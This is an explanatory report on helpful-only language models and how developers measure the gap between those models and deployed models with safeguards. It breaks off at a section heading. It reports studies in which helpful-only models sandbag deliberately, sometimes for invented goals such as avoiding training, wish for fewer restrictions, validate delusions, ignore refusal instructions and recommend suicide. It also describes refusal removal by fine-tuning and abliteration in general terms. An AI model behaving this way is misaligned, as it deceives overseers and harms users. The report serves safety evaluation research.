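# Helpful-only and deployed language models: how safeguards change harmful output, and how developers measure the difference

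## What is a helpful-only model, and what is added before release?

A helpful-only model is a version of a large language model that its developer has trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers keep such versions for testing and research. The public version has had further training to decline some requests, and it runs behind filters, monitoring and rules about who may use it and for what. Developers test the helpful-only model to estimate how much it could help someone who wants to cause harm, and they test the public version to estimate how much of that help a user can get.

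Developers keep helpful-only models mostly for practical reasons. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses will also refuse many of the questions that test how much virology it knows. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a post from two AI safety research programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives cybersecurity and biosecurity tests as the standard use. It also describes a less obvious use in research that trains new models with different values, work that an ordinary safety-trained model might resist.

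### How a chat model comes together

The first stage in building a language model is pretraining. The developer has a neural network repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) as it does so. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, lists the sources of its pretraining data as the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models for training.

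Pretraining produces a base model. It can do arithmetic, classify things and, to some extent, answer questions, but it tends to continue whatever text it gets, which makes it awkward to work with. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI recruited outside experts to attack it and look for faults ("red teaming"). The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains in a footnote that OpenAI left the base model out of its comparison of GPT-4 versions because these experts had trouble getting it to show the behaviours they were looking for.

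Developers then train the model to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. People chat with a model, see two candidate replies at each turn, and pick one. A second network, the preference model, learns to predict those picks and outputs its prediction as a score. The chat model is then trained by reinforcement learning with that score as its reward, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people picked replies only for their helpfulness, the result is a helpful-only model.

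Safety training can use the same methods with different data. It has traditionally taught models to refuse, which means withholding the help requested. OpenAI has since moved towards "safe completion", where the model helps as far as safety policy allows. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared the two approaches on safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic. The researchers sampled four answers to each prompt, graded every answer for safety, and graded the safe ones for helpfulness. Safe completion was safer on dual-use prompts, where the same answer could help a student or an attacker, and about equally safe on plainly benign and plainly malicious prompts. Its safe answers were more helpful on all three types. Counting refusals is now a less informative test than it used to be, because a model may partially answer a harmful request.

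All of this is in the model's weights. Developers then add more safeguards around the model. The simplest is a system prompt, text that the developer places ahead of the conversation. xAI (2025) found that with the refusal policy in the system prompt, its Grok 4 Fast model reasoned over the policy and refused far more harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. It reported a similar improvement for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

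Developers can also add classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block the ones they classify as harmful. To guard against chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers and controls who is exempt from them. It also pays outsiders who report weaknesses and prepares rapid responses to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help it was trained to withhold.

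Some safeguards combine behaviour trained into the model's weights with information supplied from outside the model. For example, OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk.

### One request through four states

Suppose someone uploads a compiled program that belongs to another company and asks for a way to break into it.

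The *base model* has not been trained to treat a request in any particular way. It might produce something like an answer, but it might equally continue in the style of the question or write a forum reply telling the person off.

The *helpful-only model* attempts the task, but it may fail if it is bad at finding flaws in software.

The *safety-trained model* has refusal or safe-completion training but no outside filters. It will usually decline a harmful request or offer something safer, such as an explanation of how owners find and fix flaws in their own software. A reworded request or a jailbreak may still get it to provide harmful content.

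The *deployed system* is what people use, and it consists of the safety-trained model together with its classifiers, system instructions, monitoring and access rules. Its response can depend on details unrelated to the model's own judgement. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5 let users at every access level search source code for vulnerabilities, because defenders need to do this. They block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers do that more often. The safeguards would therefore probably block analysis of the uploaded program, even if the underlying model would have analysed it.

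### Capability, propensity and uplift

Tests on these states measure different things, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

Dangerous capability is what a model can do to help cause serious harm when it tries. Company policies tend to define their danger levels by this capability. Under one of OpenAI's two conditions for "Critical" cyber risk, a model reaches that level if it can find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention. The condition does not include whether the model would agree to do this for a stranger.

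Propensity is how readily a model does something. One of OpenAI's tests gives models a difficult or impossible task and measures how often they go beyond the target they have permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. A low rate doesn't mean a model is less skilled. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) separates propensity from capability, assessing safety-relevant behaviours in one part and dual-use capabilities in another.

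Inability and refusal are easy to confuse in a transcript, because "I can't help with that" may express either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates explicit refusals on grounds of harm from statements of inability, and finds that a reply can contain both. Some models said they couldn't carry out an action and then indicated how someone might do it. The paper counts a statement of inability alone as a non-refusal, which seems right because a model that would have helped if it could has shown no reluctance.

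Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, in which a model has to run a manipulation operation by itself, shows why a developer wants results from both the helpful-only and fully trained versions. The fully trained Opus 5 refused, which left unclear whether it was capable of running such an operation. The helpful-only version tried, but performed well below the level an autonomous operation would need.

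Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. Measuring it directly requires a trial with human participants. Anthropic ran no such trials on Opus 5 because it judged that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of its stronger model, Mythos 5. Instead, it ran automated tests, including a set of virology questions with images on which Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with an expert average of 0.221. This high score does not measure how much further a novice would get in a real laboratory with the model's help.

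Test scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a harmless protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 (a copy saved partway through training) got two attempts, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Three runs are very few, and neither model was helping a person, but uplift trials are meant to detect this kind of gap between test scores and practical performance.

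| State under test | Dangerous capability | Propensity | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A poor reading, because the model is hard to steer | Little of use | Little of use |
| Helpful-only model | The most direct reading | Misleading for the released model, since training made this one comply | What people could gain if safeguards failed |
| Safety-trained model | Too low wherever the model refuses | The model's own tendencies | What people gain with no outside filters |
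| Deployed system | Too low wherever the model refuses or a filter blocks | The behaviour of model and filters together | What ordinary users gain |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do, so a test without safeguards only approximates the worst case. A test with safeguards gives a lower bound on the harm, because someone may later find a jailbreak that the testers missed.

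### Where the two aims came apart

The vocabulary dates from December 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues defined an aligned AI as "helpful, honest, and harmless" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They recognised that these aims can conflict, since an assistant that helps its user with a harmful activity fails everyone else, but they did not yet train the aims separately. Much of their work relied on a long prompt of 14 invented conversations. None of the conversations included a refusal, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour.

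Four months later Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. One group of workers asked a model for help and picked the better reply, while the other tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful reply, so that the preference model could learn what to avoid. The two aims conflicted so strongly that a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, but a model trained on a mixture could learn both. For comparison, the team also trained chat models on the helpfulness data alone, and these were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than the models trained on both kinds of data. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic's researchers started from purely helpful models to train harmless ones.

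In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card that compares two versions of the model. "GPT-4-early" had training for instruction following and minimal safety measures, while "GPT-4-launch" also had safety training. More than 50 outside experts tested the model during its development. The early version gave more detailed guidance on harmful and illegal activities, and OpenAI often used it to describe the model's risks. The launch version behaved much more safely in most cases, though OpenAI called the safeguards limited and, in places, brittle.

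A later experiment isolates the effect of the training data more cleanly. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset that grew out of Bai and colleagues' work. They trained each of three base models twice by the same procedure, once on the helpful portion and once on the whole dataset, then gave every model safe and unsafe prompts, 25 times each. The three models refused 0%, 1% and 1% of unsafe prompts after training on the helpful data alone, and 61%, 44% and 62% after training on the full dataset.

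Chehbouni and colleagues chose small, old models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) because these had little or no earlier safety training, so any new caution would come from the dataset. The percentages are very weak evidence about current commercial models.

Some of those refusals may also not have been real refusals. The team detected them by searching for key phrases such as "I'm sorry", and in many of the apologetic answers the model seemed not to have understood the question. The models probably learned to apologize in this way from their training data. In a hand-checked sample of 4,200 conversations whose replies workers had preferred as less harmful, the audit found that only about 12% contained a proper refusal or a useful explanation of the harm. In about 44% the model had failed to perform, and in about another 44% the preferred reply was harmful but the alternative was worse.

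Refusals of safe prompts also rose, from almost nothing to 34%, 16% and 26%. On a separate set of safe prompts that mentioned demographic groups, the GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of those containing "African American" and 20% of those containing "older". The near-zero refusal rate of the helpful-only models reflects their propensity to refuse and is not evidence that GPT-2 was capable of giving dangerous help.

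### Why "pre-mitigation" need not mean earlier

Developers often label their results "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". Bowen and colleagues, who want companies to publish both, define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures applied, which therefore refuses nothing. Their "post-mitigation" model has safety training, outside filters, or both, so that label covers two of the four states above. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards is an in-between case, because it has lost some of its protection but kept whatever training put into its weights. The labels are only useful when the developer says which safeguards were on.

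The "pre" also suggests that testers can take a copy of the model from just before the safety work began. This is sometimes possible. GPT-4-early was an early version, and *Constitutional AI* describes training for helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

But when a developer trains on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, as Bai and colleagues did, there may be no point at which the model has finished learning to help but hasn't begun learning to refuse. Safety work can start even earlier. OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's pretraining text, so even the "early" version presumably came after one safety measure. OpenAI also credits part of Astra's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models given safety interventions earlier in pretraining later complied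 with more harmless requests, which gives developers a reason to start early. A snapshot from before such an intervention would be only partly trained, so it would not show what the finished model can do.

In such cases, Bowen and colleagues note, the developer has to make a helpful-only model specifically for the evaluation. Anthropic describes the one it used in Opus 5's chemical and biological tests as a version "with harmlessness safeguards removed". This seems to describe a model made on purpose rather than a copy kept from an earlier stage of training.

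## How is a helpful-only model made, and how faithful a stand-in is it?

Developers use a helpful-only model as a stand-in for the one they release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the scores of a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as a rough upper bound on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. This works only if the helpful-only version is as capable as the released model and does not refuse. Training that removes refusals may miss some of them, and it may also make the model less capable or change its behaviour in unintended ways.

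### Three ways to make one

The most obvious way to make a helpful-only model is never to teach it to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. OpenAI filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of its post-training data, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query.

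A model trained without refusals can still refuse. Wang and colleagues also worked with a helpful-only o3-mini, a version of OpenAI's small reasoning model trained without safety data. It still refused in some domains, though it was often easier to jailbreak there than the ordinary o3-mini.

The 2026 study of helpful-only fine-tuning from MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program found something similar in open base models. After training on harmless maths transcripts, the models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests even though nobody had taught them to. A likely reason is that recent pretraining text contains many chatbot conversations, including refusals. The older models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on helpful data alone almost never refused, and those models' pretraining text dates from before such conversations were common.

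A developer can also start with a safety-trained model and train it further towards compliance. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on these prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it maintained its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

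Others have achieved the same result with larger side effects. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) published helpful-only versions of several open-weight models and tested each model before and after conversion. They counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives their results for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Refusals of harmful prompts | GPQA score | Maths score |
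|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89% → 0% | 66.85 → 62.56 | 87.11 → 80.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% → 0% | 60.27 → 59.10 | 81.64 → 81.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 0% | 57.59 → 51.51 | 75.00 → 63.28 |

Zhao and Dong call the loss of general ability minor. That seems fair for the 14B model, but the 8B model lost almost 12 points in maths and 6 on GPQA. The maths test has only 64 problems, so some of these differences may be noise. If they are real, anyone who used the converted 8B model to judge the original's ability would underestimate it, and would see no refusals in the transcripts as a sign of the problem. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that a developer with good training methods can avoid most of this loss.

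The third way is to edit the weights directly. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a small number of directions in a model's internal activations can account for much of its refusal behaviour. "Abliteration" removes such a direction from the weights. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers found several side effects in the abliterated model they tested, even though abliteration does not train the model on new examples of compliance.

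### How little developers disclose

Anthropic's published descriptions of its helpful-only models are short and don't quite agree. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it trains a variant of each production model to refuse less often, and it calls the variant it examined there a lightly fine-tuned version of the production model. The Opus 5 system card, from July, mentions a helpful-only version among those that exist during training and describes it as having no safeguards at all. These could be rather different models, because a model trained to refuse less often may still have some of the habits it learned in safety training. Neither description gives the data or the method.

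Wallace and colleagues kept the account of their method general for a decent reason: a detailed one might help people who want to remove safeguards from open models. They also did not release the altered weights. Zhao and Dong released their weights but not their method, which they call "relatively simple".

The secrecy is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the test results. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers found that misalignment varied drastically between existing helpful-only models, but they could not work out why because nobody has published how these models were trained. One of the researchers also wrote that they were not supposed to explain exactly how they had produced some of their own compliance data.

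### What the 2026 study found in existing models

The researchers tested five models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx-32B, which is Zhao and Dong's version of Qwen3-32B, and an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Where possible, they compared these models with safety-trained counterparts.

**Leftover refusals.** The researchers first gave the models StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. Most models complied with almost all of the requests. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused, both on StrongREJECT and on several other tests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 did too, but less often. As with a safety-trained model, each refusal lowers the capability score unless the tester separates refusals from wrong answers.

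**Misalignment.** In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers used eight questions from that study to look for the same effect in helpful-only models. Jinx did worst, as it suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users, expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally hallucinated system instructions to ignore human laws and values.

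Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help people better. The researchers consider this a natural way for a model to generalize from training not to refuse, but a dangerous preference in a very capable model. Jinx, Sonnet 4 and the abliterated Qwen model also showed some misalignment on other tests, including one based on an earlier study of harmful behaviour by AI agents.

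None of this necessarily affects a short test. A model can express a preference for fewer restrictions and still answer a virology question just as well. The risk to performance is greater when the model works alone for hours and makes many decisions, but these tests did not measure that effect.

The researchers tested for regret by asking the models about harmful requests they had already complied with. Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often disowned their answers as inappropriate. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned compliance only superficially, without a coherent character consistent with it.

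This finding doesn't affect a test made up of single questions, because the model has already given the useful answer when it expresses regret. But in a long conversation or an agentic task, the model rereads its earlier output at each later step, and a model that regrets its last answer might do the next step badly or stop. That is a guess based on the regret results, since the researchers only saw regret when they asked about the answer.

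Jinx, the abliterated Qwen model, and helpful-only Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 validated delusions that users expressed. Training a model not to refuse harmful requests apparently also made it less likely to question absurd statements.

This could distort uplift trials in particular. If a novice's plan contains a basic mistake, a model that agrees with everything would help the novice pursue the unworkable plan instead of pointing out the mistake. The trial would then underestimate how much the released model could help someone who had got past its safeguards. The study tested responses to delusions, not technical mistakes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

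Most of the helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt explicitly told them to refuse, though they could follow other system prompts. The researchers count this as a defect, and it is one if a developer wants to use the model for other research and keep it under control. It hardly matters for a capability test, because the tester wants the model to comply.

Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, much more often than the safety-trained Opus 4.5. The other helpful-only models sandbagged less than their safety-trained counterparts or about as much. The researchers tested this by repeating a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues. The system prompt gives the model a goal, and the model then reads that doing well on simple arithmetic will interfere with that goal. The researchers check whether its answers get worse.

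The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as a test and rejected the setup, while the helpful-only version explicitly put its assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The helpful-only version may simply have been obeying, since it was trained to do what people ask and the researchers had given it that goal.

If so, the result is less worrying for a routine biology test, where the prompt gives the model no reason to do badly, than for agentic tests that assign the model a role and an objective. That objective might conflict with scoring well in a way the tester has overlooked. Sandbagging lowers a capability score, and unlike a refusal, it may look like an honest mistake.

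Alibaba trains Qwen models not to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An answer counted as censored if the model refused or used the Party's framing. With reasoning turned on, the unmodified Qwen3.5 refused in 21% of cases and used the Party's framing in 72.5%, so 93.5% of its answers were censored. The abliterated version never refused, but it used the Party's framing in 96.5% of cases.

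This is the clearest example in the study of how a model can stop refusing without fully cooperating. After abliteration, the model answered every question but withheld most of what the user wanted to know. Jinx gave censored responses 55% of the time, while the three Claude models did so between 0% and 6.7% of the time, with wide margins of error. Political censorship is a special case, and nobody has shown that a helpful-only model gives similarly evasive answers about biology, but a tester who only counts refusals would not notice if it did.

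### Where the side effects come from

The researchers couldn't tell from existing models whether compliance training causes these problems, because developers may have changed those models in many other ways. They therefore trained their own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, first for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given answers, and then for reinforcement learning. They also included maths problems to preserve general ability.

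Both the Haiku and the Qwen models had many of the same defects. They showed some misalignment, which generally increased during training, and very often expressed regret about harmful answers. They also flattered users and responded poorly to system prompts. The Qwen models did become less censored, even in Chinese, although the training was entirely in English and did not target censorship.

As a control, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data and reran the supervised stage. The resulting models complied with few harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, which is good evidence that the compliance data cause at least part of the problem.

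The amount of misalignment also depended on which model generated the training data. The researchers produced compliance examples with different models, using the same prompts each time and keeping only answers that a judge considered harmful. A reader who had spent a week on similar experiments reported that plain, neutral answers caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. This result is informal and has no published figures, but it would help explain why two models that comply equally often can have such different characters.

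Starting from a base model that has never had safety training doesn't necessarily produce a cleaner helpful-only model. In the study, compliance training often caused more emergent misalignment in base models than in safety-trained ones.

### OpenAI's 7%

OpenAI had measured a similar side effect a year earlier. Wang and colleagues gave 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned behaviour to helpful-only GPT-4o, such as asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers, and 7% counted as misaligned.

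The 7% was concentrated in a few areas. In about half of the misaligned answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. OpenAI had trained this model to give cruel insults and instructions for self-harm when people asked for them, and the behaviour seems to have spread to people who hadn't asked. Wang and colleagues found no general malice across the rest of the prompts.

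The 7% is not directly comparable with the MATS and Anthropic Fellows results, so it doesn't show that OpenAI makes better helpful-only models. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. An answer in which the model only says it would like more power does not qualify. Many of helpful-only Sonnet 4's misaligned answers were wishes for fewer restrictions, which would probably not have counted as misaligned under OpenAI's measure.

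When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned helpful-only GPT-4o on some harmless datasets written by humans, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level. The same happened when they trained it on examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the way its work is scored. The bad answers were still mostly of the same few types. Other harmless datasets left the score unchanged or lowered it. The researchers did not investigate further and don't know whether other helpful-only models behave this way.

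Wang and colleagues also trained both helpful-only and safety-trained models to give incorrect answers. Supervised fine-tuning on incorrect advice made GPT-4o about equally misaligned whether or not it had been safety-trained. With reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers, helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. The team suggests that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own answers.

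Both results are relevant to developers who train a helpful-only model further to maximize its performance in a field such as biology. This training would presumably use correct answers, so there is no reason to expect effects as dramatic as those in the bad-advice experiments. But a side effect measured before the extra training may be a different size afterwards.

### Training a coherent character

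The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers suspected that training against refusals was too shallow, because it directly changes only how the model responds to harmful requests and leaves the rest of its behaviour to generalization. They proposed training a complete helpful-only character, described in a written constitution. This is close to how Anthropic trains its ordinary models, which are meant to behave according to their own published constitution.

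They tried two versions of the remedy. The simpler one added conversations with questions for the model about different parts of the constitution. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored how well the answers followed the constitution. The second version also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution, between the supervised stage and reinforcement learning.

Both versions complied with harmful requests at a high rate. Compared with models given plain compliance training, they showed less emergent misalignment, expressed less regret, and were more likely to refuse when a system prompt told them to. The Qwen models also gave fewer censored answers. The models trained on documents had the most consistent character. They very rarely expressed regret and usually replied that they had no feelings or ethical objections.

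The researchers also checked whether the remedy had merely hidden the misalignment until something triggered it. They gave the models harmful requests, then asked questions designed to detect power-seeking. The document-trained models became slightly more misaligned after the harmful requests but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models. Informal searches for other triggers found none that worked consistently. This makes hidden misalignment less likely, although such searches can only find triggers that someone thinks to try.

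Sycophancy was harder to fix. The constitutional models still often validated delusions, even though part of their training was meant to prevent this. They also showed less warmth than ordinary models. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something unrelated, many helpful-only models answered the question without acknowledging what had happened. A system prompt that emphasized compassion partly restored the sympathy. When asked which kind of model they were, the document-trained models often described themselves as ordinary safety-trained ones.

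The document-trained models sandbagged much more than the safety-trained models or the other helpful-only ones. In their reasoning, they explicitly discussed how completing the task would hinder their goals. They occasionally did this even when the researchers had given them no goal, inventing one such as getting deployed or avoiding training that would make them forget things.

When a helpful-only model is used for dangerous-capability tests, sandbagging matters more than regret. On these results, the simpler version of the remedy is therefore the better choice, even though its character is less consistent. The study doesn't establish why the documents had this effect. A model with a stronger sense of its own character may also be more inclined to protect it, but the researchers did not test that.

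### Can a developer trust its own stand-in?

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 examines one of the company's own helpful-only models, a reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.6 (the introduction to that part of the report calls it Opus 4.5). The company ran an automated audit, in which one model tests another in many situations and a third scores the transcripts. Anthropic was mainly concerned about sandbagging and found no legible evidence of it.

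This conflicts less with the study's result for Opus 4.5 than it first appears to, because the study used a scenario built to give the model a motive for scoring low, while the audit covered a wide range of behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledges that sandbagging is difficult to test for directly in many domains. It bases its conclusion that the risk is low partly on the alignment assessment of the ordinary Opus 4.6, which it considers weak, indirect evidence about the helpful-only version.

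Several of the audit's other findings match the study's. The helpful-only model almost never refused, even when the system prompt told it to. The rare exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights. The model had also become much more permissive when grading other models' responses to harmful requests. Many measures of its character got mildly or moderately worse, but they stayed within the range of Anthropic's other recent models. Anthropic says it does not generally use these variants for coding or ordinary advice, or give them the same opportunities for sabotage as its main models, which limits the damage a changed character could do.

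Two of the audit's findings are relevant to long agentic tasks. First, the helpful-only model hallucinated slightly more than the ordinary one, mainly where tools or data were missing or broken. An agent that works for hours on a difficult problem will eventually run into broken tools, and one invented result can make all the later work wrong. Second, the helpful-only model said less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic expects that both models can recognise tests equally well, and that the ordinary one mentions them more often because it tends to do so when it refuses. A tester who checks the helpful-only model's reasoning for signs of suspicion would therefore find fewer, even if the model is just as suspicious.

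The audit did not measure whether the helpful-only version kept the ordinary model's skill. Anthropic expects the two to be very similar because the fine-tuning was light. The assumption is reasonable, and Wallace and colleagues' results with gpt-oss support it for question-and-answer benchmarks. But it failed for Zhao and Dong's 8B model, and a small loss of reliability at each step could add up over a long task.

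Nearly all of these defects would lower a capability score, so a high score from a helpful-only model is fairly solid evidence of skill. A low score, such as helpful-only Opus 5's in the influence-campaign test, is harder to interpret. The model's changed character could lower scores most on long tasks like this one, and the score alone doesn't show whether it did. Even so, Anthropic may well be right that the released model couldn't run such a campaign by itself either.

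Developers could check for this with fairly little effort. Zhao and Dong compared their models before and after conversion on harmless science and maths questions, which both versions will answer. A developer could do the same with long, harmless agentic tasks. If the helpful-only version did worse on those, its scores on dangerous tasks would probably be too low.

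## Does safety training remove dangerous knowledge or only the willingness to share it?

When a safety-trained model declines a question about a dangerous virus, training may have removed the knowledge needed to answer, or it may have only taught the model to refuse. The difference matters to anyone planning for safeguards to fail. A jailbreak would gain an attacker very little if the knowledge were gone, but a jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model could expose knowledge that is still in the weights.

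Researchers can test whether safety training removes dangerous knowledge by comparing a model's scores on hazardous subjects before and after removing its refusals. The scores should be high both times if the knowledge survived, and low both times if it didn't, because brief training to comply with requests doesn't teach virology. A low score that recovers after training on unrelated text suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

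Testing whether safety training removes dangerous knowledge requires questions that a safety-trained model will answer. One widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks but harmless in itself, so models rarely refuse them.

### The Safety Gap study

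Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran this test on two families of open-weight models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). The models were Meta's Llama-3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers, by fine-tuning on safe answers only, and by abliteration, which edits the weights to remove a refusal direction.

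The team measured accuracy, compliance and text quality separately. For accuracy, it used the multiple-choice questions in WMDP and took as the model's answer whichever of A, B, C or D had the highest probability of being the first token of the reply. This gave an answer even when the model was about to refuse. For compliance, it had a language model write 1,111 open-ended harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a judge model decided whether each reply complied. For text quality, it had another model grade answers to 100 trivia questions.

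Dombrowski and colleagues then multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate "effective dangerous capability", because neither a wrong answer nor a refusal helps an attacker. The safety gap is the difference between this estimate with and without safeguards.

The table gives biology results before and after fine-tuning on harmful requests. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance rates, then rounded.

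| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
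| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

The accuracy column is strong evidence that safety training did not remove the knowledge. The fine-tuning set contained only a few dozen short conversations, far too few to teach a model biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the 405B model.

The training runs on safe answers provide stronger evidence for the same conclusion. The larger of these training sets had 1,000 examples, many of them explicit refusals. Training on it still raised compliance with bioweapon requests from 0% to 86% in the 8B Llama and from 3% to 77% in the 405B model, while neither model's biology accuracy changed.

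The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of knowledge for small models. Random guessing gets a quarter of WMDP's questions right, so a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.25. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The 1B Llama's 57% is not far above that, but a score of 85% is hard to explain without real knowledge.

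The product also leaves out text quality. Fine-tuning on harmful requests lowered the 8B Llama's trivia score from 0.93 to 0.70, although its WMDP accuracy stayed level. The 405B model's trivia score fell by only 5 points, and abliteration lowered the 8B model's by 1 point. The estimate for a small fine-tuned model is therefore probably too high. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it may also be too high because they measured accuracy on harmless questions, and a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones.

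### Why the gap grew with size

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. Their figures support this as a broad trend, but the causes differ between the two model families.

Among the Llama models, the gap doubled from 0.32 at 1B parameters to 0.65 at 405B. Larger models knew more biology and complied more often after the fine-tuning. These two effects contributed about equally, so nearly half of the increase reflects how well this one fine-tuning method removed each model's safeguards.

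The 70B Llama is an exception to the pattern because it complied with 18% of bioweapon requests even before it was modified. Abliteration raised compliance to about 99% in both the 8B and 70B models, but the gap shrank from 0.73 for the 8B to 0.66 for the 70B. The larger model was more capable without its safeguards, but those safeguards had been weaker to begin with.

Small Qwen models refused few requests. The 1.5B model complied with 75% of bioweapon requests as released, so removing its safeguards changed little. The 72B model refused most of them, and removing its safeguards had a larger effect. More than half of the difference in effect comes from the larger model's better refusals, and the rest from its higher capability once the safeguards are removed.

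A small gap can therefore mean that a model has little dangerous capability or that its safeguards were weak. For someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, the capability that remains after the safeguards are removed is a more useful measure than the gap. By that measure, the 1.5B Qwen model is more dangerous than the 1B Llama, even though Qwen's gap is 0.03 and Llama's is 0.32.

### The chemistry results

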